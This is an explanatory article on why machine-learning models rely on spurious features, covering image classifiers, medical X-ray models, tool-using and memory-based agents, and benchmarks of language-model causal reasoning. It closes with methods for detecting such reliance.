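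## Why do learning algorithms rely on spurious features?

The cancer classifiers relied on a shrimp virus because their training rewarded accurate predictions, whatever those predictions were based on. Most machine learning works this way, so a model can learn to use a spurious feature even when nobody has made a mistake with the data.

### Empirical risk minimization

The usual training method is called empirical risk minimization. Developers collect n examples, each with an input x and a correct label y, and choose a loss function ℓ, which measures how bad a prediction is. They then search for the model f with the lowest average loss on those examples:

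(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the training error. In practice, developers use a smoother loss and reduce it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

The formula does not depend on why a feature predicts the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a program that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Its training data are images and labels, with no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. A model that detects water in the background can score as well as one that detects webbed feet.

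### Cows and camels

In the standard example, a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can therefore reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

Suppose half of the training images show cows. The background matches the label in 95% of images, and the animal's visible shape correctly indicates the label in 90%, because some animals are far away or partly hidden. Background and shape are independent given the label.

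| Background points to | Shape points to | Images per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| the right animal | the right animal | 855 |
| the right animal | the wrong animal | 95 |
| the wrong animal | the right animal | 45 |
| the wrong animal | the wrong animal | 5 |

Background and shape conflict in 140 images, and the background indicates the correct label in 95 of those. The best classifier therefore follows the background whenever the two conflict, and is 95% accurate, compared with 90% for a classifier that uses only shape. Shape affects how confident the best classifier should be, but never changes its answer.

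Suppose someone uses the classifier in a region where the background matches the label in only 5% of images. Its accuracy falls to 5%, while the shape rule's accuracy stays at 90%. The training data already contained a warning sign. The classifier got every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong, so its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst) was zero.

More photographs from the same source would only confirm the 95% figure. But empirical risk minimization has no inherent bias towards backgrounds, and it would have chosen shape if the background had matched in only 85% of the training images.

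### When the real feature would be enough

This explanation works only if the spurious feature carries information that the real one lacks. But in most photographs, the animal's shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel, and models still use the background. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) investigates why, using tasks made as easy as possible: the real feature always determines the label, and a linear classifier can use it.

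Suppose a classifier computes a score for each photograph,

score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × background,

and answers "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. The background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Shape is +1 for a clearly visible cow, −1 for a clearly visible camel, and closer to zero for an animal that is hard to make out. Given unlimited time, gradient descent with common loss functions approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights that still give every training image a score of at least 1 in the right direction.

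If every animal is clearly visible, the smallest weights are 1 for shape and 0 for background. This is true even if the background matches the label in 99% of images, because any weight on the background would lower the scores of cows on sand.

But a large collection of photographs will include some difficult ones. Suppose that a few of the many cows on grass are half hidden and have a shape value of only 0.2, while the few cows on sand are all clearly visible. The camels mirror this pattern. A classifier that used only shape would now need a weight of 5 to give the half-hidden cows a score of 1. Weights of 1.67 for shape and 0.67 for background also work, since a half-hidden cow on grass scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1 and a clear cow on sand scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. These weights are much smaller, so training selects them. A new photograph of a half-hidden cow on sand then scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33,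 and the classifier calls it a camel. Using shape alone would have classified this image and every training image correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the exceptions by shape alone, divided by the size needed to classify all the images that way. They prove that the weight on the background is at least 1 − 2√r. If r is 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6, so switching the background lowers an image's score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a score of 1 into a wrong answer. In their experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, fitting more images took larger weights, so r was small when exceptions were rare. They did not prove that fitting more images must take larger weights, but they suspect that larger samples contain more difficult cases.

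Their other mechanism, a statistical skew, operates even when every animal is clearly visible. At the start of training, all images have about the same influence on the weights. If the background matches in 95% of them, the first step raises the weight on background by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times as much as the weight on shape. Later steps favour shape, but they get smaller as the loss shrinks.

With an exponential loss, the background's weight levels off at ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.47, while the weight on shape keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. With time measured as the number of steps multiplied by their size, the weight on shape takes about 6 million units to reach ten times the background's weight, and about 14 trillion to reach twenty times. The classifier would eventually ignore the background, but in practice training stops long before then.

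To test the statistical skew separately in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a spurious feature that did not. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new difficult cases, so they leave the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on this set still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set.

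In another experiment, most photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. When all the test images were greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. The researchers traced this to a less obvious association, in which the label was related to the difference between two colour channels. Checking that an obvious feature is unrelated to the label therefore doesn't always rule out a spurious association.

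The proofs apply only to linear classifiers on easy tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues themselves stress that no single mechanism explains every failure.

### Simple features come first

Their examples make the real and spurious features equally simple, but in photographs a patch of green is much easier to learn than the shape of a cow. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested what happens when a simple feature and several complex ones all predict the label perfectly. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scrambling the complex features left the AUC at 1.00, while scrambling the simplest one reduced it to about 0.5, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the complex features.

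LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how this happens in a small neural network. The network's task is like predicting whether a lamp is on from the positions of its two switches. The lamp is on only when the switches are in different positions, so neither switch alone is informative and the network has to learn the combination. The inputs also include a spurious feature, like an indicator light that usually matches the lamp, and many irrelevant features.

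Because the indicator predicts the label by itself, the network starts learning it at once. The network can also learn the combination of switches, but that feature starts out much weaker. Once the indicator accounts for nearly all the examples, little loss remains to drive further learning, and the combination almost stops growing stronger. If the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when the network has enough data that it could have learned the combination without the indicator present.

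When exceptions were more common, simulated networks did eventually learn the switches, though they also kept the spurious feature. In a simplified version with one neuron, where λ is the share of exceptions, the real feature grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ).

Reducing the exceptions from 10% to 1% therefore makes it grow about four times more slowly.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses another simplified model to show when a network initially learns a spurious feature faster than the real one. This happens when the spurious feature's basic learning speed, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds that of the real feature, where α is the share of examples that fit the spurious pattern. If 95% of examples fit, the multiplier is 0.9, so the network will initially learn the spurious feature faster if that feature's basic learning speed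 is 12% higher than the real feature's.

### Does more data help?

More data can move a network away from a simple spurious feature, as Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain by comparing learning to compression. Imagine sending the labels of N photographs to someone who already has the photographs. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever information is needed to correct its predictions. The total length of the message is

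bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label.

Suppose the background rule takes 500 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 10,000, but the shape rule saves 0.2 bits per label. The shape rule gives the shorter message only with more than 47,500 photographs (9,500 / 0.2). If the background matches so often that the shape rule saves only 0.02 bits per label, this threshold rises to 475,000. This fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's result, since the advantage of the real feature disappears as exceptions become rarer.

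Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit in an image was smaller or greater than 5. The digits' colours were associated with the answer, and in some experiments the images also had a watermark in the last column of pixels. The researchers estimated how much data it would take for one feature to replace another, then trained networks on data sets of many sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

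With more data, the networks shifted from colour to the shape of the digit, as hoped. But when the watermarks predicted the answer better than the shape did, even more data shifted them from shape to watermarks. They had avoided the watermarks at first only because there were many different patterns to memorise. A larger data set can make networks stop relying on a simple spurious feature and later start relying on a complicated one. The theory assumes that each rule uses only one kind of feature, but the networks changed gradually and used mixtures along the way.

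### Pneumonia and the hospital

The best-known medical case resembles the first version of the cow example because the spurious feature predicted the label better than anything the model could find in the lungs. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

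A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

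A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. The metal tokens described earlier were strong clues, but they were not essential, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but they varied how many of the cases came from each hospital.

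| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on data from the hospitals it was trained on. The researchers set the pneumonia rates themselves, so this is strong evidence that the imbalance caused the higher scores. The evidence that the imbalance made the networks worse elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals in the last column are wide and overlap. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the networks trained on only one, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756. The clearest harm was that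 testing at the training hospitals greatly overstated how well the network would do at a new one.

Zech and colleagues recommend testing such models at a variety of outside hospitals. Building a model for a single hospital does not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, partly because the departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) cites a study by DeGrave and co-authors in which models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays also relied on where the images came from.

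### Agents that use the wrong tool

In more recent systems, a spurious feature can affect the steps a model takes before it answers. An AI agent is a model that works in several steps and can use tools such as web search. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a needless action doesn't lower the reward as long as the answer is right.

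In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. Web search helps with the factual questions, and running Python code helps with the mathematics. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a made-up source label containing "WEB_INDEX". They then tested the trained model on mathematics problems with and without the cue.

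On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the source label and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. On harder problems the difference was 19.9 points. An agent trained without any cue showed differences of less than 2 points. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same with the label (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so a test that checked only the answers would have missed the agent's reliance on the label. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6% on the same problems.

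Cues that suggested programming did not have a similar effect on the use of Python when they were attached to the mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never got better at the mathematics. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. Attaching the programming cues to factual questions instead raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of a cue also seems to matter.

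It is plausible that agents form such habits only with tools they have learned to use well, but the evidence is a comparison of two tasks, with a single training run per condition. The same caution applies to an apparent threshold in the share of examples with the formatting cue that were factual questions. With the cue, needless searches on the harder problems increased by at least 11.7 points when that share was 80% or more, but by at most 2.1 points when it was 70% or less.

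The proposed remedy is to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. This reduced the effect of the cues to 0.3 points or less without lowering accuracy. The problems were all mathematical, and searching rarely helps with those, so the results do not show whether the penalty would also discourage searches that an agent needs.

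### Spurious patterns in an agent's memory

An agent can also act on a spurious pattern without further training. Many agents save records of earlier tasks and retrieve the ones most similar to the current task. Similarity is a form of association, so a record can seem relevant but contain nothing that would help. If the agent acts on such a record, it may save the result as another record with the same problem.

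*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested four memory systems with three language models, on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. The researchers found 21,972 spurious associations in logs of these activities. In the science experiments, for example, agents that began by picking up a thermometer succeeded more often, but only because this first step and success were both common in measurement tasks. The researchers put records of such patterns into the agents' memories and asked questions that the agents would get wrong if they followed the patterns.

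The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, on household tasks. The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which the agent followed the spurious pattern, by source of the pattern.

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded confounder | Unrecorded confounder | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 11% | 7% | 16% |
| A-Mem | 76% | 40% | 62% | 33% |
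| Mem0 | 64% | 45% | 68% | 38% |
| G-Memory | 69% | 48% | 74% | 42% |
| AriGraph | 86% | 53% | 77% | 46% |

Every memory system made the agent better at ordinary tasks but also much more likely to follow a spurious pattern. Patterns from unrecorded confounders were the most misleading, because the memory held nothing that could account for them. The comparison with an agent without memory is somewhat unfair, because the researchers put the misleading records only in memory, where that agent could not see them. The experiment shows that agents trust bad records, but it did not measure how often they would produce such records themselves.

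The paper also proposes a correction called CAMEL, which changes how agents store and retrieve records. Memory systems typically represent each record as a list of numbers. CAMEL subtracts the average of the records written at the same step, which removes what they share because of their setting. It decides what to keep without considering whether the task succeeded. During retrieval, it ranks records lower if their relevance depends heavily on features that vary mainly from one step to another.

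In household tasks with G-Memory and a different language model, Llama 4, CAMEL reduced how often the agent followed patterns caused by unrecorded confounders from 57.6% to 38.3%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. The method needs no extra calls to the language model, but it removed only about a third of the errors caused by confounders. It also assumes that whatever the records from one step have in common is irrelevant, which is wrong when the right action depends on the setting.

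## Do language models mistake correlation for causation?

Language models state causal conclusions when asked whether a drug works or what a table of data shows. An agent that searches the web because of a label in the question relies on a spurious feature, but it makes no such claim about causes. Models from 2023 and 2024 often drew the wrong causal conclusions. Recent models are much better at working out causes from the information they are given, but they still tend to answer when that information doesn't settle the question.

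### Recalling causes and inferring them

A language model can reach a correct causal conclusion in two ways. If someone asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, the model can repeat what thousands of documents say. If someone asks about a new drug and supplies a table of recovery rates, the model has to work out the answer from the table and from how patients came to take the drug. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this second way pure causal inference in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*

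A model can answer a question about smoking from recall alone, so its answer can't show whether it is capable of inference. A test can rule out recall by using letters or made-up names for the variables. In 2023 Matej Zečević and co-authors argued that language models are "causal parrots", which only repeat causal statements from their training text. If that is right, models should fail tests where they have no such statements to repeat.

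### Causes from stated correlations

Jin and colleagues built such a test, called Corr2Cause. One item describes three variables, A, B and C, with no hidden causes. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The model has to decide whether it follows that A directly causes C.

It does follow. If C were a confounder or a mediator, A and B would be correlated (unless effects cancelled exactly), so C must be a collider that both A and B cause.

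If A and B were instead correlated but became independent once C was fixed, C could be a confounder or a mediator, so the conclusion would no longer follow. In Corr2Cause, a conclusion is valid only if it is true in every graph that fits the stated correlations.

The researchers listed all 6,325 distinct causal graphs with two to six variables and turned them into more than 200,000 items. Only about 15% of the test items are valid, so a model that always answers "no" is right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score,

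F1 = 2pr / (p + r),

where p is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right and r is the share of valid items that it finds. GPT-4 scored 29.1%, compared with 20.4% for random guessing. Even this makes GPT-4 look better than it was, because a program that always answered "yes" would score 26.4%.

The best model trained on the items reached 94.7%, but it had learned to depend partly on the wording. Its score fell to 55.5% when the researchers reworded the conclusions, and to 67.9% when they renamed the variables from A, B and C to Z, Y and X.

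Better instructions improved performance without any training. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five models, one question at a time, through the PC algorithm, a procedure long used to infer graphs from correlations. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent or become independent when others are fixed. Next it identifies colliders, and finally it adds any other arrows that follow from these. With these instructions, the F1 score of Google's PaLM 2 was 64%, up from 30% with ordinary worked examples. Renaming the variables in the instructions did not lower the score.

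Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tried the same idea on reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

| Model | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | the question alone | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one prompt that lists the algorithm's steps | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | four prompts, one for each step | 79.8% |
| o3-mini | one prompt that lists the algorithm's steps | 66.3% |
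| o3-mini | four prompts, one for each step | 83.8% |

With four prompts, o3-mini found the links and the colliders almost perfectly. Its accuracy fell most at the last step, deciding whether a conclusion holds in every graph that fits. The comparison with GPT-4 is not quite fair, because the newer models were told which algorithm to use. Corr2Cause had also been public since 2023, so some of its items may have been in the newer models' training data.

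### Causal illusions

Psychologists say that people have an illusion of causality when they see a causal link without evidence for one. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) tested three models for this error in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* They wrote 1,000 sets of records, each covering 20 to 100 patients, in which a medicine made no difference to recovery. For example, the recovery rate might be 40% both with and without it. The models had to rate the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the right answer was always 0.

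The average rating was 75.2 for GPT-4o-Mini, 43.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini's rating was 0 in 28.5% of cases and Claude's in 12.1%, but GPT-4o-Mini's was never 0. A follow-up with the same main title, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), got similar results when it varied the randomness of the models' answers.

The study's design probably inflated the ratings. The scale has no negative numbers, so any random variation pushes the average above 0, and Carro and colleagues accept that this may partly explain the results. The instructions also told the models to reply with only a number, so they could not write out a count of the patients first. Some of the records concerned treatments that do work, such as paracetamol for fever, so a model might reasonably have given some weight to other evidence. However, GPT-4o-Mini gave positive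 ratings even to made-up drugs.

In another experiment, the models acted as journalists and wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations. One model wrote that clean air in Hilo, Hawaii, was driving a craving for avocado toast. GPT-4o-Mini implied causation in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. An earlier study found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines slightly more often for abstracts that warned that correlation does not imply causation than for abstracts that used causal language. Headlines are meant to attract readers, though, so this experiment measures writing style as much as mistakes about causes.

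### Passing a causal test without causal reasoning

Many newer tests use a program to generate fresh questions, so that models can't have memorised the answers. One of the most widely used is CLadder, a 2023 generator whose yes-or-no questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. They generated 9,866 new questions, and GPT-5.5 in its reasoning mode answered 94.7% correctly.

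The new questions followed old patterns. Questions about the average effect of a treatment typically give the probability of an outcome without the treatment and with it, then ask either whether the treatment will increase that probability or whether it will decrease it. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" is almost always enough to answer it, even when it also includes a causal graph and five more probabilities. In questions about collider bias, the correct answer doesn't depend on the numbers. It is "no" if the question asks whether one variable affects another, and "yes" if it asks whether it does not.

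Clarke and colleagues found these patterns by studying the generator's code and plotting the answers against the numbers. To test how well a model could answer using such patterns, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, the order of the numbers and the presence of words like "increase". It got 87% of the questions right. Four open language models initially scored between 52% and 64%, and all passed 80% after training on 2,000 examples.

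The researchers also deleted text that a causal analysis would need. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above that. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

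Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. The researchers show that shortcuts are enough for a high score, but their results for each question type cast doubt on whether the best models rely on them.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
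| Collider bias | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| What would have happened under fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All questions | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of the collider questions wrong, even though they have the easiest shortcut. Both language models got more than 93% of the questions about fixed rules right, while the random forest did no better than guessing. The deletions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can use everyday knowledge about the variables in place of a missing graph or number.

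The models all scored about 50% on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, whereas the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' success on CLadder does not carry over to other tests, but they acknowledge that the models don't seem to use the same shortcuts as the random forest. The prompt asked for one-word answers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same score, so the result may reflect the set-up as much as the models' abilities.

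Whichever explanation is right, a high CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the same public data.

### Choosing a research design

Analysts doing real research are not given a causal graph. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions from 73 political science papers and three textbooks, along with the original data. For each question, a model has to specify a research design and then estimate the effect. The benchmark scores the two parts separately, because a single score would not show whether the model chose a bad design or made a coding error in a good one.

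| What GPT-5.3 had to get right | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Type of research design | 81.0% |
| Which kind of effect to estimate | 74.7% |
| Variables to adjust for | 70.7% |
| Every part of the design | 37.9% |

The numerical estimates were better than they may appear from the last row. The median error was 13.5%, and 83.3% of the estimates fell within the confidence interval of the reference answer. The model reported a clear effect in the opposite direction in only two cases.

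Most failures were therefore in the details of the design. In 42 of the 108 faulty designs, GPT-5.3 left out variables it needed to adjust for. In others, it missed a natural experiment. For example, one study estimated how having sisters affects men's views on gender roles by using the sex of each man's next-younger sibling, which is close to random. GPT-5.3 identified the right cause and outcome but proposed an ordinary comparison with adjustment, which didn't make use of that randomness.

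The scoring behind the 37.9% figure is somewhat harsh. In 28 cases, the design compared people or places just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won and those who barely lost. GPT-5.3 called the result a "local" average effect, while the reference answer was "conditional". Many researchers use the model's term. But accepting it would raise the share to only 54%, even if those 28 designs had no other faults.

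One study of home visits to infants also accounts for 24 of the 33 wrong choices of design type. GPT-5.3 treated it as a randomised trial. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question misled the model. Recall of the original home-visiting programme is another possible explanation, because that programme was a randomised trial. The version that statisticians use for practice leaves out some of the treated children so that the groups are no longer comparable.

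### Are language models causal parrots?

GPT-4's results on Corr2Cause fit the parrot view well. The later scores don't, because no document states whether A causes C in a puzzle about letters. However, the models might have memorised some of the puzzles.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) provides better evidence. Its program makes up a causal graph, generates data from it and has a language model write a matching story. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both the decision to irrigate and the amount of erosion.

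All twelve models tested could recover the graphs from the stories almost perfectly. This mostly takes careful reading, since the causal links are stated in the text. Deciding whether the data are enough to estimate the size of an effect is harder. The subsidy is what statisticians call an instrument, because it affects erosion only through irrigation. Researchers can use an instrument to estimate the effect of irrigation among farmers whose decision to irrigate depends on the subsidy, but estimating the average effect among all farmers requires further assumptions. A model asked for that average should therefore decline to give a number.

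On the harder of two exams, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 90.4% of the questions that called for a definite choice or for declining to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85.4%, and Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, passed 47.4%. Results were stable when the researchers changed the stories and variable names but kept the graphs, so the models were not just recalling facts about irrigation or soil. They could still have learned patterns in how the program writes questions, but that is less likely here than with CLadder, which had been public for years.

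The best current language models therefore do more than repeat causal statements. They probably learned the methods of causal inference from textbooks and papers, but they can apply these methods to problems that nobody has written about.

Language models are worse at recognising when those methods can't give an answer. The most common reasoning error in CausalDS was claiming that the data determine an effect when they don't, usually because the story contained an instrument. Even models that answered nearly every solvable question correctly declined to answer only about half of the unsolvable ones. They were overconfident about solvable questions too. In three quarters of the cases where a model's 95% interval missed the true value, the estimate itself was good but the interval was too narrow.

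## How can reliance on spurious features be detected and reduced?

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a model reaches its answers, whether the task is causal reasoning or image recognition. The model's performance on cases where a spurious feature points to the wrong answer is more informative. Several tests are designed to find or create such cases. Several training methods aim to improve performance on them, but most work only if someone has already identified the feature.

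### Accuracy by subgroup

The simplest check is to divide the test cases by label and suspected feature, then measure accuracy in each group. For the cow and camel classifier, the groups would be cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. That classifier failed completely on two of these groups but was still 95% accurate overall because both groups were small.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to find tumours in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue. They used images from two hospitals whose slides have different tints, and arranged the data so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the tumours from the other. On 200 validation images with the same imbalance, the network was 99% accurate, but its two errors were the only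 two images in one of the four groups formed by hospital and tissue type. On a test set with equal numbers from every group, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst group.

This test takes little effort, but it needs cases where the suspected feature's value was recorded, so it can't detect reliance on a feature that nobody has thought of.

### Testing at a new site

Testing a model at another hospital can expose a spurious feature that nobody suspected, but the average result can hide failures. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too. Some researchers have taken this pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", as a sign that harmful spurious features are rare in practice.

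Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several tasks. In one task, the models learned from four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. Across all 71,433 images from a new hospital, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new images was 0.85. But they found 50,000 of those images for which the correlation was −0.83, meaning that models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these images.

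| Task | New cases | Largest subset where better models tended to do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities in chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (about 75%) |
| Toxic comments online | 52,823 | 25,000 (about 50%) |
| Tumours in tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (about 40%) |
| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumours in tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (about 25%) |
| Animals caught on camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 (about 25%) |
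| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. This is a loose description of the table, because the table includes any subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. With a correlation that weak, the best model on average could still be one of the better ones on the subset. The description fits smaller subsets better, such as the 30,000 X-rays (42%) for which the correlation was −0.99 and the ranking of the models was almost exactly reversed.

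To find these subsets, the researchers recorded which models classified each new case correctly. They gave each case j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the subset includes the case, and used gradient descent to minimise

correlation between accuracy on familiar data and on the subset + λ × (S − Σ sⱼ)².

The second term keeps the subset close to a chosen size, S, and λ sets how strictly.

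Searching for the worst result in this way can exaggerate a problem. Suppose model A classifies 80 of 100 new cases correctly and model B 70. Both are right on 60 cases, only A on 20, only B on 10, and neither on 10. If someone leaves out the 20 cases that only A got right, A is right on 75% of the remaining 80 and B on 87.5%. Model A is better overall but worse on this 80% of the data, and this would happen even if neither model used a spurious feature.

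Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the cases with one set of models and measuring the correlation with another. A subset that depended on the quirks of particular models would not reverse the ranking of new ones. The reversal weakened but persisted when the second set consisted of different types of network. Random subsets didn't produce it, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified cases rarely did.

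The reversal is therefore probably real, but the percentages are hard to interpret. The check tested new models on the same cases, and each percentage is the largest that the search could find, not the size of a group that a hospital could recognise. In the X-ray data, for example, one category of lung-lining disease had a rate of 68% in the selected subset and 61% overall, which would hardly help a doctor decide when to distrust the model. The reversal could also have causes other than spurious features. If hospitals label the same abnormality differently, a model that has learned one hospital's conventions very well may do worse at another. Salaudeen and colleagues' preprint said that accuracy on the line is "often" a product of averaging, but their published abstract says that it "can be".

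In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found a similar reversal without selecting cases. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, some of the small gains in accuracy at familiar hospitals came with losses at a new one. The researchers think earlier studies missed this because those studies compared different networks after a fixed amount of training. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. In such cases, a developer who keeps the version most accurate on familiar data will discard one that would do better elsewhere.

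### Changing one feature

An intervention tests whether a model relies on a suspected feature by changing only that feature in a single input. This is more direct than comparing groups of cases, which can't show whether the model responds to the feature or to something that usually accompanies it.

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They asked each question twice, changing only a word for the patient's gender. The model changed its answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for high blood pressure. A record cannot both show and not show a disease, so a changed answer reveals an error even when nobody knows the right answer.

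Editing is harder if nobody knows which feature to change. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models to propose suspicious patterns in text and to test them. One of its datasets is MNLI, in which a classifier must decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs that contain the word "never". A classifier could use the word as a shortcut, but the association doesn't prove that it does.

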